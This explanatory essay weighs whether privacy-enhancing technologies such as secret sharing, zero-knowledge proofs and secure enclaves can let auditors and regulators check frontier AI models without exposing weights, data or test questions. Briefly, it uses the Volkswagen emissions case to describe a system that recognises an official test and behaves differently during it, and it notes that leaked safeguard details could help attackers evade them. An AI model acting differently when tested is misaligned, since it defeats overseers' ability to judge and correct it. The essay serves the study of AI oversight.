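# Can privacy-enhancing technologies reconcile AI oversight with secrecy?

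## Secrecy, oversight and the tools meant to reconcile them

Outside oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that someone other than a system's developer checks the developer's claims about it. The developer may be a company or a state laboratory, and the overseer may be an auditor, a specialist evaluator, a regulator or another state. Privacy-enhancing technologies let people compute on information, or prove facts about it, without handing it over. Cryptographers and statisticians developed them over the past half-century, and some researchers now propose using them to oversee AI.

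Privacy-enhancing technologies have been proposed for AI oversight because overseers need to see things that developers have reasons to hide. In early December 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements a voluntary accord with the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that such auditors need deep access to non-public information to do their work. They also warn that this access could expose valuable property, or assets critical to national security, to leaks, theft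 or sabotage.

### What overseers need and why developers withhold it

The most sensitive item is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. An overseer with access to them can study the model's internal activity or retrain it to find abilities that its safeguards conceal, but a thief who copies them has the whole product. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) estimates that the most advanced commercial models of the time cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and gives national security and misuse as further reasons to protect them. A model can sometimes be stolen without its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. US security agencies warned in September 2026 that China-based companies were doing this to American models, according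 to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026). Generous access to a model's answers therefore also carries some risk.

Code, taken broadly, includes the model's architecture and training methods. Overseers use this knowledge to work out why a model behaves as it does. Developers hide it mainly because of competition. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival who reads the code saves a great deal of money. Details of the safeguards are also sensitive because an attacker could use them to get around the safeguards.

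An overseer may want the training data in order to look for illegal or harmful material, or to tell whether a model solved a test problem or had already seen the answer. Developers reply that the data cost a lot to assemble and may contain personal information. Bucknall and colleagues add a less respectable motive, which is that opacity can protect a developer from copyright claims. Even a small disclosure can end in court. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and argued that its datasets are trade secrets "valuable precisely because they are not public", in the words that Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quoted. A federal judge refused to halt the law, as Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI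 Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reported. An appeals court heard xAI on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

Logs record what users asked, what the system answered and what happened inside it. They are the best evidence of how a system behaves in ordinary use, but they also contain a lot of private information. News organisations that are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement sought a sample of ChatGPT conversations. In January 2026 a federal court upheld an order for 20 million of them, stripped of identifying details, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI complied, though its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* calls the demand an invasion of users' privacy. An auditor who asked for the same logs would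 meet the same objection.

Compute records show how much processing power a developer used, on which machines and for what. An overseer can use them to look for a large training run that the developer never disclosed, a practice that Brundage and colleagues call compute accounting. A competitor could use the same records to estimate the size of the next model, and a foreign government could use them to judge how far a national programme has advanced. Brundage and colleagues think it unlikely that competing governments would grant each other the deep access that real verification requires. Some barriers are also outside the developer's control, since privacy law limits access to certain datasets and export controls may prevent a foreign auditor from seeing certain information.

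Overseers also have information to protect. If a developer sees the test questions, it can train the next model on them, which makes the score a poor measure of the model's abilities. Questions about cyberattacks may themselves be dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars recognised the official emissions test and changed how the engine ran during it. They define a privacy problem as an overlap between what one party requires and what the other wants to keep private, and a mutual privacy problem as an overlap in both directions. They look for what is in effect a double-blind evaluation, in which the evaluator does not see the weights and the developer does not see the questions.

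### The tools

Secure multiparty computation is a protocol that lets several parties compute an agreed result without showing one another their inputs. Each party splits its input into random-looking pieces, distributes them, and then works only on the pieces it holds. In theory, any computation can be done this way. The drawback is network traffic, since the parties must exchange messages throughout. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) contrasts it with homomorphic encryption, which computes on data that stay encrypted and needs fewer messages but far more computation.

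A commitment is a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. A developer feeds a file and a random number into a mathematical function and publishes the short string it produces. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string, and the developer cannot feasibly find a second file that fits it. For example, a developer who committed to a model's weights on the day of a safety test could not later pass off other weights as the tested ones. The commitment gives no information about whether the model is safe.

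Zero-knowledge proofs go further, convincing a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Trask and colleagues use the example of a driving licence: a doorman needs to know only that the holder is old enough but has to look at the whole card, whereas a cryptographic proof could establish that fact alone. For AI, the statement might be that a particular hidden model produced a particular answer. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a system in which the provider returns such a proof with each answer and keeps the model's weights secret. The system translates the model's arithmetic into equations that a verifier can check with little computation.

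A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to read. The developer loads the weights, the evaluator loads the questions, an agreed program runs, and only the agreed result comes out. Before loading anything, either side can ask for an attestation, a certificate signed by the hardware that identifies the code in the enclave. One proposal, *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, would put a language model inside the enclave to do the auditing on behalf of two parties who do not trust each other. Enclaves are attractive for large models because they run ordinary software at close to ordinary speed. But their protection depends on the chip's engineering and its maker's signature as well as on mathematics.

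With differential privacy, whoever holds the records adds random noise to a result before publishing it, enough that any given result is about as likely with or without any one record. A reader then cannot tell with any confidence whether a given person's conversation was counted. A number called epsilon limits how much the result may reveal, and a smaller epsilon means more privacy and more noise. Deleting names offers no such guarantee, and Trask and colleagues point out that people with enough outside information have sometimes identified the people anyway.

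### A sum of three secrets

A small example shows what one of these tools can and cannot do. Suppose three developers, A, B and C, used 5, 8 and 12 units of computing power last year. They are willing to learn the total but not to disclose their own figures. They agree to keep only the last two digits of every sum, so 205 counts as 5.

Each developer splits its figure into three shares. A, whose figure is 5, picks two numbers at random between 0 and 99, here 41 and 77. It then chooses the third, 87, so that the three add up to 205, which counts as 5 because only the last two digits are kept. B and C do the same with their figures. Each developer keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.

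| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum (last two digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure | 41 | 77 | 87 | 5 |
| B's figure | 63 | 20 | 25 | 8 |
| C's figure | 90 | 35 | 87 | 12 |
| Total of the column | 94 | 32 | 99 | 25 |

A now holds 41, 63 and 90. The 63 from B doesn't help A guess B's figure, because B was equally likely to send 63 whether its figure was 8 or 80. Each developer adds up its column and announces the last two digits of the total, which gives 94, 32 and 99. These add up to 225, and the last two digits, 25, are the true sum, which the developers have found without any of them revealing its own figure.

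The procedure assumes that all three follow the steps and enter honest numbers. The arithmetic doesn't prevent C from entering 3 instead of 12. Trask and colleagues treat input verification as a separate requirement. It is important in oversight because the party with the data is also the party under suspicion.

Even if everyone is honest, the sum also reveals something about the other developers' figures. A knows that the sum is 25 and that its own figure is 5, so B and C together used 20. B and C can do the same subtraction. If A learns from a press report that B used about 8, it can work out that C used about 12. With only two developers, each would learn the other's figure exactly.

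Input privacy protects the data that go into a computation. The shares provide it, since the procedure reveals nothing to a developer about another's figure beyond what the sum itself implies. Output privacy limits what others can infer from the result, and here there is little of it. Trask and colleagues explain the difference with a letter. The envelope keeps the postal service from reading the letter, which is input privacy. Output privacy concerns what the recipient can deduce from the opened letter, and a stronger envelope does not change that. Similarly, better encryption would not stop A from subtracting 5 from 25. The developers would have to publish something less exact, such as a rounded or noisy total.

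Secure multiparty computation and enclaves protect inputs, and differential privacy protects outputs. Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs let an outsider check hidden data, or what somebody did with the data. Because the tools do different jobs, an overseer will usually need a combination of them.

### The trade-off curve and three meanings of "dissolve"

Each way of organising an inspection can be plotted as a point on a chart, with the developer's secrecy on one axis and the overseer's knowledge on the other. Some points are bad choices because another arrangement would give one side more without giving the other less. The remaining points form the trade-off curve, which economists call the Pareto frontier. In the example, without cryptography, the three developers could publish their figures, keep them secret, or hand them to an accountant whom all three trusted. Secret sharing adds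 a way to learn the total without an accountant.

Advocates often say that privacy-enhancing technologies dissolve or resolve the conflict between oversight and secrecy, and the word can mean at least three things.

Reconciling oversight with secrecy can mean removing the conflict between them. OpenMined, an organisation that builds software for this purpose, told a US government agency that privacy-enhancing technologies "can resolve this tension", because auditors can get answers to specific questions without exposing the underlying data or the weights. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, an account of OpenMined's software, also says that privacy, security and trade secrets need not block outside researchers. This may be true when the answer itself is harmless, but it is not true in general, because the answer the three developers agreed on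 revealed some information.

A more modest meaning of "reconcile" is that the tools improve the trade-off between secrecy and oversight without removing it. *Federated Computing* (2024), a survey of the technical field, draws the trade-off curve with and without these tools and marks a point with the same privacy and greater transparency. Trask and colleagues also write of expanding this frontier, and say the methods are not complete solutions.

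Sceptics suspect that privacy-enhancing technologies only shift trust from one party to another. An overseer who relies on an enclave no longer has to trust the developer, but has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Gloria Z (2026) writes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that enclaves could replace human trust with verifiable constraints, but doubts whether their security assumptions are acceptable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes a similar view of checks between states, concluding that the methods for basic evaluations are nearly solved in theory but that existing hardware may not be secure enough. Shifting trust can still be worthwhile when both sides trust the manufacturer. An American company and a British regulator might both trust an American chipmaker, but a Chinese ministry probably would not.

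Most of the dispute is about which of these meanings is true, and for which kind of oversight. The tools are well suited to questions that both sides can settle in advance and that have short answers, such as a compute total or a test score. Exploratory work is harder. In the ChatGPT case, OpenAI offered to run the search terms itself and hand over only the matching conversations, which is roughly how a privacy-preserving query works. The court ordered it to hand over the whole sample, reasoning that conversations outside the search could also be relevant. National Law Review observes that when one party controls the search, the other may argue that it cannot check whether the results are complete. Cryptography could prove that the search ran correctly, but it could not identify the terms the plaintiffs should have asked for. Some of what Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have, such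 as interviews and casual conversations with employees, is not a computation.

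## The case that overseers can learn more while developers reveal less

The optimistic view rests on the idea of structured transparency. Trask and colleagues define a system as having this property to the extent that it enforces agreed rules about who may know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge. Their examples include long-established practices such as the secret ballot, which produces an accurate count while keeping each vote private, and the use of bomb-sniffing dogs, which lets a guard clear a bag without opening it.

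The theory doesn't determine which rules are good. Trask and colleagues call the tools "morally agnostic" and point out that a company could keep its users' data perfectly encrypted while processing it and still use the results to manipulate those users. They argue only that once people have agreed on who should know what, technology can now enforce the agreement much more precisely than envelopes and contracts could.

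### Why sharing one fact means sharing many

The theory begins with the copy problem, which is that whoever receives a piece of information controls it from then on. The sender can threaten to sue over misuse but usually has no technical way to prevent it. A developer that gives a regulator its training data therefore has to consider what the regulator, or anyone who hacks the regulator, might later do with the data.

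Bundling makes this worse, because it is rarely possible to share one fact without revealing others. Police who want to know whether a suspect was in a certain street receive a video of everyone who walked down it. Sometimes the format causes this, but often the extra information makes the fact believable. For example, a doorman checking someone's age needs to see the rest of the driving licence to trust the date of birth on it.

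*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds the edit problem, in which the holder of a record can change it before passing it on without the recipient being able to tell. For example, a company that buys access to an audited model can't tell whether the developer has modified it since the audit.

The usual remedy is a trusted third party, such as an accountant, who looks at everything and reports only the answer. But the accountant then knows more than anyone else and could misuse that knowledge, so somebody has to watch the accountant. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive enforcement problem, or recursive oversight.

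The theory describes five capabilities meant to address these problems. Two of them, input privacy and output privacy, appeared in the example of the three developers. The others concern trust in the information and control over it. Trask and colleagues illustrate all five with their comparison to a letter, and Bluemke and colleagues apply them to outside evaluation of an AI model.

| Capability | In a letter | In an evaluation of an AI model |
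|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope | Researchers run agreed tests on the model but cannot copy it |
| Output privacy | Leaving sensitive details out of the text | Nobody can reconstruct the model from the results |
| Input verification | The signature | The developer proves which version the researchers tested |
| Output verification | An unbroken wax seal | The developer proves that it ran exactly the test the researchers asked for |
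| Flow governance | A safe that only the recipient can open | Access to a sensitive model needs the approval of several parties |

Verifying information normally means giving up some of its privacy. A tax auditor, for example, has to read the accounts to check that they are accurate. The optimists' central technical claim is that cryptography reduces this need for disclosure. A zero-knowledge proof can establish one property of a hidden record, and an auditor can run a test on data that stay hidden and confirm that the test ran correctly. Trask and colleagues see two main benefits: people can limit what they share to the facts a task requires, and small organisations can audit information that nobody would give them.

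They also concede that the copy problem "can never truly be solved" and say it arguably should not be. An overseer who learns an answer can still repeat it to anyone. The tools can only limit how much the answer reveals, and law and social pressure have to govern what the overseer does with it.

### Applications to AI and to rival states

Bluemke and colleagues apply the theory to AI governance. A developer that publishes a model's weights lets everyone examine the model but can never take it back, which is a severe form of the copy problem. If it keeps the weights and lets outsiders query the model through an interface, it can set rules and withdraw access when someone discovers a harmful ability.

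One proposed solution to the edit problem is a public registry of audited models. The maker of an education app could then check cryptographically that the model it uses is the one that passed an audit for use with children. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) develops a similar idea for companies subject to the European Union's AI Act. A company proves that an approved model produced a given output from approved data, and an auditor then judges whether this satisfies the regulation.

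Other applications concern users. The developer of a therapy chatbot could check its answers against safety guidelines without reading anyone's conversation. People could also report AI accidents anonymously while proving that they work for a particular institution. Bluemke and colleagues saw the need for this when unverified screenshots of Microsoft's Bing Chat, some of them doctored, spread on Twitter. These proposals are mostly sketches, and their value depends on how well they work together. For example, an audit is of little use to the app maker if the registry and the developer's software can't exchange records.

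Eric Drexler, who proposed the name "structured transparency", applies the idea to security in *Security without dystopia* (2024), arguing that we can avoid both invasive surveillance and vulnerability. Software can enforce many of the controls he proposes. For example, it might limit how many queries an investigator can make, show only recent records, or require several key-holders to agree before the investigator looks further. In the most ambitious version, an AI system in a secure environment reads everything and reports only specific threats.

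Drexler argues that even enemy states often gain by revealing selected facts, provided that the rest stays secret. *Security without Dystopia* gives the example of the United States and the Soviet Union, which let each other inspect missile sites and production facilities, with limits on how often and how closely. They also exposed the contents of their missile silos to satellites, so that each side could confirm that the other was keeping to arms-control agreements. If states could reveal facts more selectively, they could make agreements that they can't make now. Drexler hopes this might offer a way out of the security dilemma, in which each state arms because it can't tell whether the other's preparations are defensive. *Defense favoured coordination* makes a related case for using AI systems as intermediaries, to which rivals could confide information that they would never share with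 each other.

The Cold War precedents show that hostile states will accept limited disclosure when it suits both sides. They support the second half of this argument less well, because the inspectors relied on their own eyes and cameras, whereas a state that relies on software has to trust the software. Drexler lists trust, complexity and reliability among the unsolved difficulties, and suggests that states let each other examine the design and operation of such systems.

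### When two sets of secrets collide

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict between a developer, m, and an evaluator, e, using sets of information. The developer's private set, Pₘ, is the part of its information that it wants to keep from the evaluator. The evaluator's required set, Rₑ, is the part of the developer's information that the evaluator needs. Pₑ and Rₘ are the same sets with the roles reversed. A mutual privacy problem exists when Pₘ overlaps with Rₑ and Pₑ overlaps with Rₘ. "Information" here includes assurances, such as the assurance that a secret has stayed secret.

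Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 unpublished questions about cyberattacks, and a developer has a model with 100 billion weights. The weights are in Pₘ and the questions are in Pₑ. The evaluator can keep the questions secret by running the test on its own computers, but then it needs the weights, so Pₘ and Rₑ overlap.

If the evaluator uses the developer's interface instead, it doesn't need the weights, but the developer can read every question. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers want assurance that evaluators are staying within agreed limits, and the simplest way to get it is to read the questions. That puts the questions in Rₘ, and the second pair overlaps too.

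In practice, one side either gives up some secrecy or withholds material from the test. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on "semi-private" questions and did not run their fully private set through the company's interface. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026).

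But neither side needs everything in its required set. The evaluator needs a score and proof that the score came from the model the public will use. The developer needs proof that the agreed test ran and that nothing else happened. Limiting the sets to these needs removes the weights from Rₑ and the questions from Rₘ, so both overlaps disappear.

A test score contains far less information than a model's weights. A score out of 1,000 can take 1,001 values, or about 10 bits of information, while 100 billion weights stored at 16 bits each come to 1.6 trillion bits. A secure enclave can release the score without revealing the weights, as Google DeepMind and its partners showed in a pilot in August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that such tests "eliminate this compromise" between exposing the questions and exposing the weights.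 OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* claims more cautiously that the software can move the trade-off curve.

Privacy-enhancing technologies can resolve the conflict when the information an evaluator needs is bundled with information the developer wants to hide, but not when the two are the same. If the developer wants to hide the score, for example, then the score belongs to Pₘ, and no rewriting of Rₑ can remove it, because the score is what the evaluator needs.

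### The core argument and what it needs

The main argument for optimism is that privacy-enhancing technologies could give an overseer the one fact it needs without the thousands of others that usually come with it. The extra information doesn't help answer the overseer's question, but it exposes the developer to theft, lawsuits and competition, so the developer refuses the request or offers something less useful. If a tool can deliver only the needed fact, with proof that it is true, the developer is safer and the overseer is no worse off. The overseer may even learn more, because the developer can answer questions it would otherwise have refused.

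One objection is that the surplus is sometimes useful. Bucknall and colleagues discuss an outside audit of an Anthropic model, after which Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. They reply that deeper access for evaluators would recover many of the benefits of collaboration, and that independence may be worth some duplicated work. This is a reasonable way to protect the evaluator's secrets, but it makes the evaluation depend on generous access to the developer's secrets.

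The argument also assumes that the overseer can specify the question. Asking whether a dataset contains a particular book may be enough for a copyright dispute, but Bucknall and colleagues think such queries are probably not enough for an auditor searching for unknown kinds of harmful material. Answering even a precise question may require information that no computer can supply. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the examples of a medical claim that depends on a physician's judgement and a proposed molecule that a laboratory must test for toxicity. It treats the physician or laboratory as an outside source that the checking program consults, and tries to extend zero-knowledge proofs to such cases. Earlier work it cites found limits on how short proofs of this kind can be, even when nothing has to be kept secret.

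Optimists have a partial answer in Drexler's idea of an AI system that searches for patterns in data hidden from the overseer. The language-model auditor of *Auditor in a box*, for example, could monitor a developer's systems for safety problems while its enclave proved to outsiders what the auditor was allowed to look for. The overseer would then have to specify only the kind of problem and the form of the report, but the result would depend on the language model's judgement.

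The tools must also work on real systems at a tolerable cost. In 2023, Bluemke and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked the general-purpose software needed for widespread use. OpenMined has worked to close this gap since 2017 and describes many of the obstacles as mundane, such as firewalls and partners who update their software at different times. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still listed confidential evaluation at scale as a research priority. Interest has grown quickly. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a workshop in May on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI without unrestricted access drew more than 100 researchers and engineers.

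Finally, both sides have to at least accept the answer. Bucknall and colleagues observe that outside evaluations rest on voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes the terms can walk away. They also warn that a badly written legal requirement could instead favor evaluators and leave models poorly protected.

A developer that expects a good score has a reason to welcome a test whose questions it could not have seen. A developer that expects a bad score lacks that reason, but the tools would take away a respectable excuse for refusing. Trask and colleagues predict that once the technology lets companies serve people without a copy of their data, companies will find it harder to insist that they need one. By the same reasoning, a developer would find it harder to insist that nobody can check its model without being able to steal it.

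## The case that trust only moves, and the case that secrecy is not the obstacle

Sceptics raise two independent objections to this case. Some argue that cryptography replaces trust in the developer with trust in other people, about whom the overseer may know even less. Others think secrecy was never developers' main reason for refusing outside checks, so they doubt that developers would accept such checks even if the tools worked perfectly. In a two-part essay on why cryptography had done so little for privacy, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made points that support both objections.

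### The people behind the proof

Narayanan's *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 1* (2013) contrasts cryptography for security with cryptography for privacy. When someone pays by card online, the buyer, the shop and the bank all want to keep the card number from thieves, so they all want the encryption to work. But a privacy tool often protects people from the organisation that has to install it. AI oversight has a similar conflict, since the developer usually runs much of the system that is supposed to check it. Narayanan adds that mathematical assumptions tend to break down where a system meets the real world. For example, thieves can steal digital cash by breaking into the software that stores it.

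*Cryptography, Trust and Privacy* (Balsa, Nissenbaum and Park, 2022) develops the argument in detail. To a cryptographer, a trusted party is one that a security proof assumes will follow the rules, and removing such parties is a standard goal. But the proof covers only a written specification. A programmer has to turn the specification into code, a compiler (usually written by someone else) has to translate the code into machine instructions, and an operating system has to run them faithfully. A mistake or hidden weakness at any stage can undo the protection, and every software update brings the risk back. Cory Doctorow calls this "trust all the way down" in his newsletter Pluralistic (2022). He recalls that Ken Thompson, who helped create Unix, once admitted, perhaps as a joke, to hiding back doors in a compiler that other programmers used to build their own compilers.

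Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a chatbot it can't inspect refuses dangerous requests. The developer supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the model with a certain fingerprint refused at least 950 of 1,000 agreed requests. Somebody chose those requests, set the threshold and decided what counts as a refusal. Programmers translated the model into equations, and reviewers may or may not have checked the translation. Some proof systems start from secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps a copy of them can forge proofs. If the developer also publishes noisy usage statistics, somebody picks epsilon, which controls the amount of noise. If it uses an enclave, the regulator must also trust the chip's maker. Even if the mathematics is flawless, a bad decision by any one of these people can make the result worthless.

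Balsa and colleagues imagine a conversation between a cryptographer and a user who is comparing DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to record searches, with an invented rival that cannot read them. The cryptographer prefers the rival because it relies on a technical guarantee. The user asks what would happen if the rival quietly removed the cryptography, and the cryptographer answers that an expert could examine the code and would probably notice. The user concludes that the choice still depends on whom to believe. A regulator with no cryptographers on its staff would have to reason the same way.

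Experts are also scarce. In *What Happened to the Crypto Dream?, Part 2* (2013), Narayanan cites a study that found 11 web services with a flaw that every cryptography course covers. He expects privacy tools to fare worse than ordinary security software. A few specialists can write and check one password library for everybody, but a privacy-preserving computation has to fit its particular task, so fewer specialists look at each one. Audits also vary from task to task.

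### When a powerful company runs the tool

*The PET Paradox* (van Gend, Bertulfo and Gürses, 2026) makes a harsher version of the argument. It argues that large technology companies use privacy-enhancing technologies in ways that increase their control over other businesses and governments.

One of its examples is contact tracing during the Covid-19 pandemic. Academics and engineers designed a protocol that let phones detect risky contacts while preserving privacy. The protocol had to run constantly in the background, which phone operating systems block, so it needed help from Google and Apple. The companies built their own version and let health authorities' apps use it on fixed terms. At first, this version gave the apps data so heavily summarised that epidemiologists struggled to calculate a person's total exposure in a day, as van Gend and colleagues recount. Some loss of detail was deliberate,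 because the protocol was meant to protect privacy, but two companies ended up deciding how much a public authority could learn. An AI developer that designed the only interface through which auditors could query its models would have similar power.

Van Gend and colleagues also describe a commercial case. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to get users' consent before tracking them across other apps, and offered advertisers a more private substitute that reports results later and in less detail. But it exempted its own tracking across Apple's apps. Apple's share of the advertising market tripled, and Britain's competition authority has suggested the exemption may be one reason.

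The legal scholar Michael Veale argues that being able to run the protocol can, in the right conditions, substitute for holding the data. In *Denied by Design* (2025), he adds that privacy-enhancing technologies can make outside study harder. When a platform encrypts the workings of its recommendation system, its own engineers may lack the data they need to improve it, and outside researchers are even worse off.

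Elizabeth Renieris, writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, accepts that privacy-enhancing technologies reduce some risks but warns that relying on them too much "risks making privacy the handmaiden of surveillance and technological overreach" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Why PETs (privacy-enhancing technologies) may not always be our friends*, 2021). Murphy and Shrishak (2026), in *Protecting the 'Privacy' in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, similarly object to treating privacy as only confidentiality. In oversight, the corresponding danger is that a developer proves one narrow property and people assume someone has examined the whole system.

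### When moving trust is a gain

Moving trust may still improve where it ends up, as Balsa and colleagues grant in their discussion of messaging apps. WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages so that only the people talking can read them, but either provider could add a few lines of code to send itself the messages. Doing this secretly would take more effort than reading messages stored on its servers, and outsiders would be more likely to notice. Signal also publishes its code, which spreads trust among the experts willing to inspect it.

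Secret sharing can go further, because no single recipient can reveal the secret. A developer could, for example, send one share of its compute figure to a regulator's server and the other to a university's. If the servers collude, they can combine the shares and recover the figure, a weakness that *Silent Guardians* (2026) considers inherent in two-server schemes of this kind. But it notes that if the servers must jointly prove that they computed correctly, they cannot falsify the output undetected, even if they collude. Collusion would then be a greater risk to the developer's secrecy than to the accuracy of the overseer's result.

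There are often good reasons to expect the parties won't collude. *P²RAG* (2026) lists several, including the law, the cost and conflicting business interests. It cites Signal, which uses enclaves from different platforms to avoid depending on one hardware manufacturer. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) divides trust between the chip maker and the platform operator, so a breach requires both to fail.

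The benefit of splitting a secret depends heavily on whether the shares leak independently. Suppose three organisations hold one share each, all three shares are needed to recover the secret, and each organisation has a 1 in 20 chance of leaking its share. If the leaks are independent, the chance that all three leak is 1 in 8,000. An additional 1 in 50 chance of an event that exposes all three shares, such as a flaw in software the organisations all use, raises the total risk to slightly more than 1 in 50. Adding a fourth organisation with the same software would hardly reduce it.

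This is why Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, ask how one organisation could build a distributed-trust system when it is a single party. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025) rejects arrangements in which one administrator controls every server, or in which all the servers sit in one cloud datacentre, where a malicious employee could read the memory of each. A developer that ran three servers under three names would therefore distribute very little trust.

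In some cases, a developer and a regulator could run a secure computation between themselves without an outsider, each using software from programmers it trusted. Such computations are slow for large models, which is partly why people use faster methods that require trusting chip makers. However, the two sides would still have to agree on what to compute, and the regulator would still need evidence that the developer had entered the real model. These two problems are the hardest part of the sceptics' argument to answer, because dividing the secret among more parties solves neither.

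### Secrecy as a pretext

The other sceptical view is that even a perfect tool is useless if developers decline to use it. Narayanan thinks the toughest barrier to privacy tools is economic, because companies make money from the secondary uses of personal data that the tools would prevent. He rejects the usual explanations for why the tools are rare, which are that nobody wants privacy and that cryptography is too slow. He thinks only regulation is strong enough to overcome the economic barrier. An AI developer may have a comparable incentive not to use these tools if it stands to lose more from what an auditor finds than from what an auditor leaks.

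*Privacy Pretexts* (Van Loo, 2022) collects cases in which companies used privacy arguments to avoid competition and accountability. For example, financial institutions under investigation withheld files from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, saying they had to protect their customers' data. Van Loo concedes that such claims usually contain some truth, which makes them effective. Van Loo's earlier paper, *The Missing Regulatory State* (2019), notes the irony that the companies that watch individuals most closely have been unusually free from regulatory monitoring. It concludes that the tension between regulation and privacy is "largely illusory".

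Developers may have other reasons to resist. One is liability, since a company that has been told of a danger cannot easily claim later that it didn't know. Veale writes that one motive for encrypting platforms is to avoid liability by not seeing what happens on them. Another reason is embarrassment. In *Statement on DMCA lawsuit*, the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that companies often use the courts to silence security researchers who have awkward things to say about their products.

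Companies may also want to control the findings. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has published conditions for independent work. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that these conditions cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage. An evaluator who wants another invitation has a reason to write a more favorable report. Bak-Coleman uses invented characters to make this point, so the paper identifies an incentive but does not show how often evaluators give in to it. Encryption would not remove the incentive, because the developer would still choose whom to invite.

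Overseers also need money. In Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*, a former official who helped set up the US government's AI safety work in 2023 recalls that its evaluation team had neither the funding nor the access to work alongside the leading laboratories. Better privacy tools might have helped with access, but they would not have provided the funding.

The disagreement is over how much developers expect to lose from unwelcome findings. Suppose a developer values the goodwill from an outside check at 10, and expects to lose 8 from leaks, 2 in staff time and 5 from unwelcome findings. The losses total 15, so it refuses. A tool that eliminated leaks would reduce the losses to 7, and the developer would agree. But if it expected to lose 12 from the findings, its losses would be 14 even with the tool, and it would still refuse. The sceptics believe that most developers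 are in this second position.

Their evidence shows that such motives exist but gives less indication of how much they matter. Van Loo's examples mostly involve customers' data, whereas a model's weights are valuable property that a thief could use immediately. Where the fear is genuine, the tools can "tip the scales" towards sharing, according to the *PETs Adoption Guide* from the CDEI, a British government advisory body.

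Even a refusal would be more informative once the tool existed. Until then, both developers in the example could cite the risk of leaks, and an overseer could not tell them apart. With the tool available, only the developer that feared the findings would refuse, and it would need a new reason. Unfortunately, it could always borrow one from the argument about trust and say that nobody has reviewed the code well enough.

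Exposing the real reason also achieves little unless somebody can act on it. Van Loo thinks US regulators, most notably the Federal Trade Commission, already have monitoring powers that they do not use. If a regulator is willing to use such powers, the tools could deprive a company of its best legal or political defence. Otherwise, the company might offer a narrow private check and advertise it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

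### Four points of dispute

The first disagreement between the optimists and the two kinds of sceptic is about whether the mathematics removes the drawbacks of oversight. *When PETs misbehave* (2023) attributes much of the tools' appeal to the promise of privacy without any loss of function. Secure computation can keep the inputs private without such a loss. But noise reduces accuracy, proofs take computing power, and a true answer can reveal private information, so the question is how large these drawbacks are in a real audit.

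They also disagree about whether trust shrinks or only moves. One way to judge a design is to count how many independent parties would have to fail before a secret leaked, and how many before a result was false. The two counts can differ. If ten organisations guard a model's weights but the developer alone writes the test, the weights are well protected, but a failure by the developer is enough to produce a false result.

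Another dispute is whether less access means weaker checks. The optimists think an overseer can do without the surplus information. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limited access, information and time can make evaluations less rigorous. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further and calls for access equivalent to an employee's, because some dangers arise long before a model is finished and depend on the company's own procedures. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its point about procedures is still difficult for the optimists, because testing the finished model would not reveal how staff respond to a warning.

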